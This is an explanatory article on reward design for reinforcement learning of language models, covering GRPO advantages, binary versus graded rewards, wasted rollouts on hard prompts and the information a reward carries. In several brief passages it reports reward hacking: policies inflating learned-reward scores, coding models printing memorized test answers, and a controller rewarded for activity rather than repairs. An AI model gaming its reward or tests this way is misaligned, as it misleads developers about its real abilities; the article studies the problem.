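# Reward Signals for Hard Tasks with Graded Correctness: What Binary and Sparse Rewards Can Teach Language Models

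## How a language model learns from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the system so that actions that score well become more common. For a language model, the action is a piece of text (an answer, a program, a plan) and the score is the reward. Developers usually apply the method late, after a model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents and, often, to imitate example answers that people wrote. The method is appealing because it can train a model without anyone writing good answers, as long as someone can grade the answers the model produces.

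Much of this training uses a binary score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This works well for arithmetic. Its effect is less obvious on problems the model almost never solves, or on tasks like planning research, where some answers are better than others but none is simply right. The effect depends largely on what happens to the score after grading.

### The training loop

The model in training is the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer, so sampling from it several times gives several different answers. The policy as it stood before the reinforcement learning began is the base model. One round of training goes like this:

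1. The training program draws a prompt, say a mathematics problem.
2. The policy produces several complete attempts at it. Each attempt is a rollout.
3. A grader gives each rollout a number. A grader that decides whether the answer is correct is a verifier.
4. An update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring rollouts likelier and the low-scoring ones rarer.

The next round starts from the changed policy, with fresh rollouts. Training can take millions of rollouts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the reasoning models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first, R1-Zero, was trained for 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. That makes about 5.3 million rollouts, some of them tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) long.

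Step 4 is the policy gradient. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives its general shape in one line, which for a whole answer reads:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y the rollout, θ the model's parameters and πθ(y | x) the probability that the policy assigns to y. The second factor is the direction to move the parameters to make this rollout more likely. The first factor, A, is the advantage, which measures how much better the rollout scored than expected. The update makes the rollout more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, and the size of A scales the update.

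The reward enters only through A, so it doesn't need to be differentiable, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) explains. It can therefore come from anything that outputs a number, including a compiler or a test suite. But the model never receives the reasons for a score.

That leaves the question of what to expect. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network to predict the reward, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

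advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Take a group of four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. The correct rollout's advantage is 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong rollout's is −0.25 ÷ 0.43, or about −0.58. Training therefore pushes the model strongly toward the correct rollout and less strongly away from each wrong one. The three wrong rollouts get the same advantage even if one slipped in its last line and another was gibberish. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four under the root, a common alternative, gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. If all four rollouts had scored the same, every advantage would be zero, because the spread within a group is GRPO's only source of direction, as *Expert-Guided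 Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) stresses.

In the standard outcome-scored form, every token in a rollout then gets the same advantage, even if the first half is sound and the second half is wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Doing so gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts get the same reward. In a group of 16 rollouts with one success, the successful rollout gets an advantage of 3.87, while in a group with eight successes, each successful rollout gets 1. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.94 and 0.5. Liu and colleagues, who proposed a variant without the division in 2025, consider the extra weight a bias. Lambert replies, in effect, that a lone success on a hard prompt may be exactly what the model should learn from.

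GRPO also limits how far training moves the policy. It clips the effect of large changes in probability, and the original version adds a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the base model. Many recent recipes for reasoning omit this penalty. Later algorithms such as GSPO and CISPO change the clipping but keep the group-relative advantage, so the arithmetic above also applies to them.

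### Four properties of a reward

Writers often use "binary", "sparse" and "outcome" interchangeably because the most common reward is all three, but a reward can have one of these properties without having all three.

A binary reward has two possible values, while a graded reward has more. A reward that a program can check may be graded. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), for example, defines verifiable rewards as whole numbers from 0 to some K. When DeepSeek trained R1, it used a graded reward based on the share of words in the model's reasoning that were in the target language. This reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

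A reward is sparse or dense depending on how often it gives a signal, and "dense" has two meanings here. A reward can be dense within one rollout, with scores along the way. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) contrasts this with outcome-level rewards, which are zero at every token except the last. A reward can also be dense across failed attempts, so that near misses score higher than hopeless ones. Clay and colleagues used this second kind to train small models to produce an exact film quotation. Each attempt got a single score at the end, based on its edit distance from the target (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the two), so different failures could get different scores.

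Outcome and process rewards differ in what the grader looks at. *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training software agents, starts from an outcome reward, which gives the agent a point only if its final patch passes a hidden set of tests. Because a lucky fix can pass the same tests as a robust one, the framework adds a process reward, for which a language model reads the whole record of the agent's work and grades habits such as writing a test that reproduces the bug. This reward is a single number for the whole record, so a process reward need not be dense within a rollout. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that rewards for length or formatting are dense but credit no step of reasoning, and that they can favour wordy answers whose content is no better.

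How clear or noisy a reward is depends on how well its score tracks quality, so binary rewards can be noisy too. For example, a verifier that expects 0.5 and rejects 1/2 gives a correct answer a score of zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier by two error rates, one for accepting wrong answers and one for rejecting right ones, which can differ.

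A reward can be graded and still sparse. Suppose the reward is a program's measured speed if its output is correct, and zero otherwise. It can take thousands of values, but if 99 of 100 attempts crash, nearly every rollout scores zero.

A reward can also be dense and misleading. In *Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*, Wheeler and Lofwall trained a controller to steer a fixed code-writing model through program repairs by choosing an action at each step, such as running the tests or stopping. With a hand-designed dense reward, the controller solved none of the held-out problems in any of five training runs. The reward encouraged activity: the controller ran tests far more often than one whose reward took costs into account (31% of actions against 8%) and stopped less often (4% against 19%). The demonstration was deliberately minimal, with a controller of about 7,000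 parameters.

The film quotation is a milder case. Rewarding a weak model by edit distance raised the rate at which it produced the exact words from about 0.5% to nearly 50%. But a model already taught the quotation did worse with edit distance than with the binary reward, probably because a close approximation earned almost as much reward as the exact words.

A reward's richness is how many differences between answers it reflects, and its clarity is how reliably those differences match the quality people want. Grading more finely or more often adds richness but may not improve clarity.

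### Where correctness stops being binary

A program that passes seven of its ten tests isn't ready to ship, and a binary reward gives it the same zero as an empty file. Its test pass rate, 0.7, could serve as a graded score, but it may overstate how close the program is to correct. The seven tests it passes might check only trivial inputs, while the other three test the actual problem.

An engineer who wants a fast circuit can use a simulator to measure the speed of each candidate design. There is no correct speed, so someone has to pick a threshold for a binary reward. Every competent design scores 1 if the threshold is too low and 0 if it is too high. A graded reward based on the measured speed gives more information and is about as reliable as the simulator.

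A good reply to a parent asking about a child's fever gives the right dose, lists the warning signs, asks the child's age and explains when to see a doctor. A reply that omits one of these is still partly good, and giving the wrong dose is much worse than failing to ask the child's age. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that accounts for these differences with a rubric for each conversation. Physicians write a list of criteria and give each one a weight.

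Experts disagree about a research proposal. One reader finds it original, another thinks it unworkable, and the experiment that would settle the matter takes years. A grader can easily score the proposal from 1 to 100, but there is no agreement on which scores are right, so the finer scale adds detail to the reward without making it clearer.

### Why binary rewards became standard

Chat models had mostly learned from reward models, which developers train, usually on human comparisons, to predict how good an answer is. GRPO also first used one. In November 2024, *Tulu 3*, a report on a family of open models, replaced the reward model with a verification function and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer earned 0, so the reward was binary. The training set had roughly 30,000 prompts, covering school mathematics,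 competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a program can check. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. Adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward gave lower GSM8K scores and noisier results than using the verifiable reward alone.

*DeepSeek-R1*, published two months later, reported much larger gains. R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians. Its reward came from rules that checked the final answer or ran the program, plus a second reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. DeepSeek decided against learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without improving the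 quality the score is meant to measure. Retraining a reward model to keep up would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

Binary rewards took almost no computation, since they came from comparing a number with an answer key. They were also unambiguous, and they were harder to game than learned scores, which allowed longer training runs with less risk of instability.

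Most of this, though, supports checking by rule, and a rule can output more than two values, as a simulator that measures speed does. DeepCoder, an open coding model from 2025, illustrates the narrower argument for using exactly two. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, its developers rewarded a program only if it passed every sampled test within a time limit, which stopped the model from printing memorized answers to public tests or handling only the simple cases. A reward based on the share of tests passed would have given these tricks partial credit. Cai and colleagues likewise report that many RLVR systems reduce their rewards to 0 and 1 to make verifiers harder to hack.

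This kind of training doesn't work without a good verifier. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who built DeepCoder, found that popular coding datasets contained problems with flawed or missing tests, which produced empty or misleading rewards and destabilized training. They kept only problems whose official solutions passed all the tests. DeepSeek acknowledged that dependable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. For these tasks it used learned reward models, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

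### Which tasks suit this kind of training

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, generalized from this experience in July 2025. His "verifier's law" holds that AI is easier to train on a task the more verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that matter:

1. Objective truth: people agree on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes seconds.
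3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the check tracks the real quality of a solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem.

Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, offered a shorter list of requirements that November: the environment must let a model start fresh attempts, make many of them, and receive a reward for each (quoted in Willison, 2025).

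Wei's example of a task with all five properties is fitting 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. Google's AlphaEvolve found a better packing by guessing and checking. The circuit design also has all five properties if the simulator is fast. The program has the first four if its tests are good, and the fifth only if passing more tests means being closer to a solution. The medical answer is harder to classify, since physicians agree on much of it but a person or model has to read each reply. The research proposal lacks at least the first two properties. Wei's example of slow checking is a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test.

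He says nearly every popular benchmark of the past ten years has the first four properties, and most lack the fifth. He adds that averaging the binary reward over many examples still gives a continuous reward. This average is a smooth measure of a model, but it does not rank two answers to the same problem, and GRPO only compares answers to the same problem.

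## How much a binary reward tells the learner on hard tasks

GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all have the same score. With a binary reward, the chance of identical scores depends only on the group size and the success rate p, the probability that one rollout on the prompt is fully correct.

Suppose the policy samples G rollouts independently. The chance that all of them are correct is p multiplied by itself G times, or p^G, and the chance that all of them are wrong is (1 − p)^G. A group can't be both, so the two chances add:

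P(no gradient) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* works this out for a success rate of 0.1 and groups of eight. The first term is negligible and the second is 0.9^8, so 43% of groups yield no gradient. The same sum for other success rates gives:

| Success rate p | No gradient, G = 8 | No gradient, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
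| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 18.5% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 98.4% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a prompt the policy solves 90% of the time wastes as many groups as one it solves 10% of the time. Doubling the group size helps a good deal at a 10% success rate but hardly at all at 0.1%, where it takes about 693 rollouts to have an even chance of at least one success.

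The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so an average over a dataset can hide the problem. If the policy always solves half the prompts and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50%, but no group gives a gradient.

By contrast, a group with both correct and incorrect rollouts produces a usable update even when successes are rare. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* that the size of the update is roughly proportional to the sum of the positive advantages, provided that correct rollouts all move the parameters in one direction and incorrect ones in another. With k correct rollouts out of G, that sum is √(k(G − k)). In a group of eight, it is 4 when half the rollouts succeed and 2.65 when only one does. One success therefore still produces an update about two-thirds of the maximum size, so the difficulty on hard prompts is getting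 that success.

"No gradient" here means no gradient from the reward. A KL penalty, if the training recipe includes one, still contributes. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems that a small model either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. When the model trained on these problems, the KL penalty dominated the update and mainly kept the policy close to where it started.

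### Why the useful prompts run out

Training changes which prompts are useful. As the policy improves, it nearly always solves prompts that it used to solve half the time, and the groups for those prompts turn uniform. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the number of prompts with every rollout correct kept rising during training. Such prompts seldom become useful again. When Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for three passes through its data, 81.2% of the prompts that it fully solved in the second pass stayed solved in the third.

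A prompt with a success rate near zero tends to stay there, because its own groups of sampled answers rarely change the policy. The success rate can also fall further. *DAPO* reports that in early runs, the policy's answers to some prompts became nearly identical. Identical answers get identical scores, so a prompt that used to produce an occasional success may then produce none.

Prompts that are too hard and prompts that are too easy can both waste a large share of a batch. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) report in *Prompts Live on an Arc* that about half the groups in a batch drawn at random from the training prompts are uniform, and that this share grows as the policy improves. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* trains a model to rewrite search queries and reports that, under a binary reward, 18% of groups failed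 entirely and only 6.5% had any variation in reward. If both figures describe the same training run, the remaining three-quarters of the groups were all correct, and most of the waste came from prompts that were too easy.

Hard tasks that give no signal at first can also become informative during training. *Selective Rollout* (2026) trained agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household, where the share of uniform groups averaged 42% and fell slowly. This is consistent with a policy that fails whole groups at first and then begins to succeed on some attempts. All prompts share one set of parameters, so practice on easier tasks can raise the success rate on harder ones. As success rates change, a list of good training prompts goes out of date. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) found that a large fraction of prompts moved between high, low and zero usefulness from step 500 to step 1,000.

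### What it costs to discard uniform groups

The best-known remedy is dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* introduced. The training program draws more prompts than it needs, discards every group that is all correct or all wrong, and keeps drawing until mixed groups fill the batch. *DAPO* added it last in a series of changes to plain GRPO, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 42% to 50%. That eight-point gain came on top of the other changes, so dynamic sampling might add more or less on its own.

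If half of all groups are uniform, filling a batch with non-uniform groups takes twice as many rollouts, and if two-thirds are uniform, it takes three times as many. Okonkwo and colleagues measured 2.4 to 2.9 times as many rollouts as plain GRPO. Kim and colleagues used three times as many, and each training step on a 14-billion-parameter model took 453 seconds, compared with 248.

*DAPO* reports that the extra rollouts hardly changed total training time. In a system that waits for every rollout to finish, a few very long ones determine the wait, so running more alongside them adds little delay. The model also needed fewer updates to reach the same score.

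Whether dynamic sampling is worthwhile therefore depends on whether updates or rollouts are the main constraint. Okonkwo and colleagues found that, for the same number of updates, it beat plain GRPO by an average of 1.6 to 1.7 points across six mathematics benchmarks. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, however, it needed more rollouts than plain GRPO to reach the same accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 42.0 million rollouts with dynamic sampling and 16.0 million with plain GRPO, while a 14-billion-parameter model needed 4.9 million and 4.1 million. Their version always drew three times as many prompts as it trained on, which probably overstates the extra rollouts required wherever fewer prompts would have filled the batch.

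Dynamic sampling also did harm in one case. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that the model improved less with dynamic sampling than without it. The paper's explanation is that the filter may remove the correct answers and leave only worse ones to compare. That doesn't fit DAPO's rule, which keeps or drops a whole group, so the cause remains unclear.

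*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that discarding uniform groups narrows training to problems of middling difficulty, because groups from the hardest prompts are almost always discarded. The batch does narrow this way, but those groups contributed nothing before the filter either. Okonkwo and colleagues prove that filtering only rescales the expected update, without changing its direction. A stronger objection is that filtering does nothing for hard prompts. At a success rate of 0.01 and groups of eight, getting one mixed group takes about 13 groups, or 104 rollouts. At 0.001 it takes about 1,000 rollouts. *Reinforce-Ada* gives harder prompts more rollouts, which raises the chance of a success on each prompt, but finding a success still takes about as many rollouts.

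Other methods are designed to avoid generating the wasted rollouts. Kim and colleagues' method first generates a few trial rollouts per prompt, such as 16 of 64, and generates the rest only if between 12.5% and 75% of the trials succeed. With 64 or 128 rollouts per prompt, it reached the target accuracy with 1.5 to 1.9 times fewer rollouts than plain GRPO. With 16 per prompt, the reduction ranged from none to 1.4 times. Okonkwo and colleagues keep a running estimate of each prompt's success rate and choose prompts likely to give mixed groups. Their method scored slightly higher than dynamic sampling while generating 48% to 57% fewer rollouts. Such methods save compute by leaving the hardest prompts for later, when the policy may have improved.

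### How length lowers the success rate

Many hard tasks are long, and length alone can make success rare. Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability 0.9. The success rate is then 0.9^n, which is 12% for 20 steps and 0.5% for 50. In groups of 16 rollouts, 13% of groups would give no gradient on the 20-step task, compared with 92% on the 50-step task.

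By the same arithmetic, a binary reward barely reflects early progress. On the 50-step task, a model that improves its reliability per step from 0.80 to 0.85 cuts its errors by a quarter, but its success rate rises only from one in 70,000 attempts to one in 3,400, so nearly every group still scores zero. Later gains are more visible. Raising the reliability from 0.90 to 0.95 lifts the success rate from 0.5% to 7.7%, and raising it to 0.99 lifts the success rate to 61%. A score that seems to jump may therefore reflect steady improvement in reliability per step.

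Real tasks are more forgiving than this if the model can notice and repair its mistakes. They are also less regular, because one early misunderstanding can spoil every later step. But the basic difficulty remains, and length also makes it harder to tell which steps earned the reward. A theorem on signal and noise, covered under credit for steps, makes this loss precise.

### Counting the bits

The problem discussed so far is that some groups give no gradient. According to a separate argument, even the groups that do give one carry very little information.

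Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is what you learn from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely. If one answer was much likelier, you learn less on average, because you could mostly have guessed it. For a binary reward with success rate p, the average is the entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.01, a success gives 6.6 bits of information but happens only once in 100 rollouts. Each failure gives about 0.014 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits per rollout. This average shrinks as p falls further, whereas showing the model the correct answer to a question with only one right answer teaches it more the less likely it was to produce that answer.

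| Success rate p | Most a binary reward can convey, H(p) | Being shown the one right answer, −log₂ p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 0.001 | 0.01 bits | 10 bits |

These amounts look even smaller compared with the length of a rollout. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes this comparison in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). During pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, it gets information from every token. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows at most about 16 bits per token, but Ord estimates about 3 bits for most of training, because a model that has already read a lot can partly guess what comes next. As a rough check, Ord also gets 3 bits per token by dividing GPT-4's storage, about 30 trillion bits if it has a trillion parameters,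 by an assumed 10 trillion tokens of training text.

A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a binary reward, which carries at most one bit, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. An agent that works through a million tokens gets less than a millionth of a bit per token. Since generating and learning from a token takes roughly the same computation in pre-training and reinforcement learning, Ord concludes that reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of computing. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* also notes that reinforcement learning teaches a fixed number of bits per rollout, however long the rollout is. A model that answers 21 to an arithmetic question learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether it got the order of operations wrong or slipped in the arithmetic.

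The power laws that describe pretraining suggest that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of training. If so, a model improving from one success in 100,000 to one in two spends most of its training at success rates where a binary reward conveys less than a tenth of a bit. Reinforcement learning would then be efficient only near the end, once other training has made the model fairly good at the task.

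Even counting one bit per rollout can overestimate the information in a group's rewards. Suppose 16 rollouts give 16 different answers to a question with one right answer. At most one of them can be correct, so only 17 reward outcomes are possible, 16 with one success and one with none. The group's rewards therefore carry at most 4.1 bits, about a quarter of the 16 bits we would get by counting each rollout separately.

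Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may learn less in either kind of training. A bit about whether the task succeeded may also be worth much more than a bit about the wording of a hasty message-board comment.

### What a finer score changes

A graded reward can carry more information than a binary one, which carries at most one bit. A score from 0 to 10 has eleven levels, so it can carry at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, and it reaches that ceiling only if all eleven scores are equally likely. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates 3.3 bits for a scale from 1 to 10, compared with a theoretical ceiling of about 17,600 bits for 1,024 tokens of written feedback. Against a shortage of a thousandfold or more, three and a half times as much information is a small improvement. A finer scale raises the ceiling, but Ord doubts that a model could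 extract more than a few useful bits from it.

The effect on missing gradients is much larger, because with a graded reward a group yields no gradient only if every rollout gets the same score. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.001 and groups of eight, a binary reward gives no gradient 99.2% of the time. If 90% of the failures still score zero and the rest score higher, the figure drops to about 43%. If the failures spread evenly over the ten levels below full marks, it drops to about one in ten million. In practice the gain is closer to the first case. For the query-rewriting model, replacing the binary reward with a graded one raised the share of groups with differing rewards from 6.5% to 44%.

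Differences in reward within a group don't guarantee a useful gradient, though, since adding a random number to each score would also produce them. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the 0.01 difference is only noise in the judge's scoring, GRPO still pushes the model toward the fourth response as strongly as if it were the only correct one. A graded reward can therefore supply the missing gradient on hard prompts, provided that the differences among failures are real.

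### Why a few bits may be enough

The main reply to the information argument is that the bit count is correct but doesn't measure how useful the bits are for the task. Most of the bits in pretraining concern details irrelevant to the task, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose, whereas the one bit from a binary reward concerns exactly the outcome the developer wants.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) explains how this could work. For example, rollouts on a word problem that mixes metres and centimetres will differ in phrasing and layout, and only some will convert the units first. Those that convert the units succeed more often, so over many rollouts the updates toward converting add up. Any given phrasing is about as common among the right answers as among the wrong ones, so the updates for and against it cancel. A model that learns by imitating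 one worked solution can't make this comparison, so it has to treat every token as equally important and uses capacity to store the phrasing along with the method.

The other half of the reply is that a strong base model has less to learn from the reward. It can already do algebra, write programs and check its own work, though it may do these things unreliably or at the wrong moment. Picking one of 1,000 existing habits takes only about ten bits, while building a habit from nothing could take far more. This would explain why reinforcement learning was so slow for the older systems that learned Atari games from random starting parameters. They had to learn everything from the reward, including how to make sense of the screen.

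The reply therefore gives no reason to think that a binary reward could teach a randomly initialized network English. It also implies, and the other side agrees, that a model facing an unfamiliar kind of task may first need ordinary training on similar material so that some of its rollouts succeed.

### How the arguments fare against training results

In practice, models have improved more with binary rewards than the few bits per token would suggest. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts at most 5.3 million bits in the rewards for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, one for each rollout. That is about two-thirds of a megabyte, yet R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold. *DAPO* took a 32-billion-parameter base model from near zero to 50% on AIME, though each batch of 8,192 rollouts could convey at most a kilobyte.

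If the gains depend on so little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small added set of parameters called an adapter. One run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, so the rewards could convey at most 320,000 bits. The smallest standard adapter for that model has 3 million parameters, and training it alone matched the accuracy of training the whole model.

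Morris and colleagues trained just 13 parameters, 26 bytes in all, which control fixed random matrices inside a 7-billion-parameter model. Training them by GRPO with a binary reward raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, while training them by imitation on worked solutions raised it to 83%. With 120 parameters, the model scored 95% with GRPO and 84% with imitation.

The result is striking, but much of the gain may have come from learning how to present answers. Under a different training and testing setup in the same paper, the untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers raised that to 91.8%. The comparison with imitation also changes both the training method and the source of the solutions, since the imitating model learned from solutions it hadn't written.

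Results on harder tests are more informative. Training 13 parameters raised the same model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training 196 raised it to 53.2%, and training the whole model raised it to 55.2%. Most of the improvement therefore fits into a few hundred bytes, and the rest takes more. The model came from the Qwen family, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed more parameters for the same gain, as one would expect if the number of bits required depends on what the base model has already learned.

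Reinforcement learning may end up making only a small change to a model, but a sparse reward can have trouble finding that change when training is restricted to a small adapter. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) compressed the effects of reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter model to a few kilobytes in four areas, including programming and database queries. The compressed models kept enough of their gains for the researchers to prove that they would beat the base model on new problems of the same kind. The better way to get a small adapter was to train a large one on the reward and then have the small one learn from it token by token. Training the small adapter directly on the reward lowered the guaranteed accuracy by about 15% on average.

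Distillation, in which a model learns token by token from a stronger one, tests more directly whether more bits help when they are relevant. The student writes its own rollouts, and the teacher grades every token. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that a model reached 70% on the AIME this way after 1,800 hours of GPU time, compared with 17,920 hours for reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds that the laboratories using the method all justify it by contrasting feedback on every token with one number per attempt.

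The teacher gave feedback on thousands of times as many points in each rollout, but the saving was only about tenfold. So denser information does help, but most of the extra bits must have been redundant or unimportant. The method also needs a teacher already good at the task, so it can't be the whole explanation for how the best model gets better.

The number of bits a reward conveys matters most when a task requires a fact the model cannot work out. In *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post covering 60 small training runs, models had to memorize a random number. Models that saw the number needed about the same few examples whatever the size of the range, while models that learned only whether each guess was right needed a number of attempts proportional to its size. Because the number was random, nothing from pretraining made one guess better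 than another. Identifying a number between 1 and 1,000 takes about ten bits, but a guess conveys only about 0.01 bits at first, so the search takes hundreds of guesses.

Most real tasks fall somewhere between the random number and the school mathematics, and neither argument shows where. The reply gives no way to predict how many bits a new ability will take. If training succeeds, its defenders can conclude that the ability needed few bits, and if it fails, that it needed many, so the reply is hard to refute. It also overstates how clean the signal is, since a correct answer can come from a lucky guess and every token in that rollout gets the same credit.

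Ord's argument, by contrast, gives exact upper limits on the information in a reward but doesn't establish how much each bit improves the model, so it doesn't explain why reinforcement learning works as well as it does. Ord guesses that the limited information makes the improvement narrower. Pretraining on everything people write improved models in thousands of areas that nobody had chosen, while reinforcement learning mostly improves the tasks in its training set. Testing this would require comparing models on subjects left out of the reinforcement learning, so mathematics scores aren't enough if the training was also in mathematics.

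The two arguments lead to the same conclusion when the policy never solves a prompt. H(p) is zero, so the reward conveys no information, useful or not, and any progress has to come from other prompts or a different kind of signal.

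## What a binary reward leaves unspecified among answers

A binary reward gives every successful answer the same score. A circuit that barely reaches its target speed gets the same 1 as one that runs twice as fast, and a lucky guess scores the same as a sound proof. All failures score 0, whether the answer is "I don't know" or a confident falsehood. Training still changes how often the policy gives each kind of answer, sometimes in ways the developer didn't intend.

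### Where the pass mark falls

Suppose the policy proposes four circuit designs for one prompt, and a simulator scores their quality at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. To turn these scores into binary rewards, the developer has to choose a pass mark. The table shows the advantage that GRPO computes for each design under different pass marks. The last row shows the advantages when the reward is the quality score itself.

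| Reward | Quality 0.3 | Quality 0.5 | Quality 0.7 | Quality 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass mark 0.4 | −1.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Pass mark 0.6 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass mark 0.8 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| Pass mark 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quality score | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

With a pass mark of 0.4, the policy mostly learns to avoid the worst design, and the design of quality 0.5 becomes more likely. With a pass mark of 0.8, the policy mostly learns to imitate the best design, and the 0.5 design becomes less likely. With a pass mark of 0.6, the policy moves as strongly toward the 0.7 design as toward the 0.9 design. If it finds 0.7 designs more easily, they will make up most of its successes, and training will mostly reinforce them. When all its designs for a prompt pass, it stops learning from that prompt, even if none is better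 than 0.7.

The pass mark also affects whether the reward favors risky policies. Suppose one policy always produces a design of quality 0.7, and another produces 0.9 half the time and 0.3 the other half. The steady policy has the higher average quality, and with a pass mark of 0.6 it also has the higher expected reward, 1 against 0.5. With a pass mark of 0.8, its expected reward drops to 0, while the erratic policy's is still 0.5. A mark that favors the erratic policy may suit an engineer who will build only the best of many designs, but it would be a bad choice for training a model that gives medical advice.

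### Why correct answers can lose variety

Even when all correct answers are equally good, a binary reward doesn't specify how the policy should divide its probability among them. If a problem has three correct solutions, a policy that always gives the first has an expected reward of 1, and so does a policy that gives each a third of the time. Dymetman (2026) bases an account of lost diversity on this fact in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Diversity matters because repeated attempts at a hard problem help only if they differ, though researchers dispute how much diversity trained models lose.

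A binary reward allows a policy to put all its probability on a single correct answer but doesn't require it, because a policy that spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers is also optimal. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) go too far in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* when they state that any optimal policy puts all its probability on a single answer unless something in training encourages variety.

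A KL penalty breaks the tie. With a penalty of strength β, training maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ base model)

The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to its base-model probability times e^(reward/β). All correct answers have the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor and stay in the same proportions.

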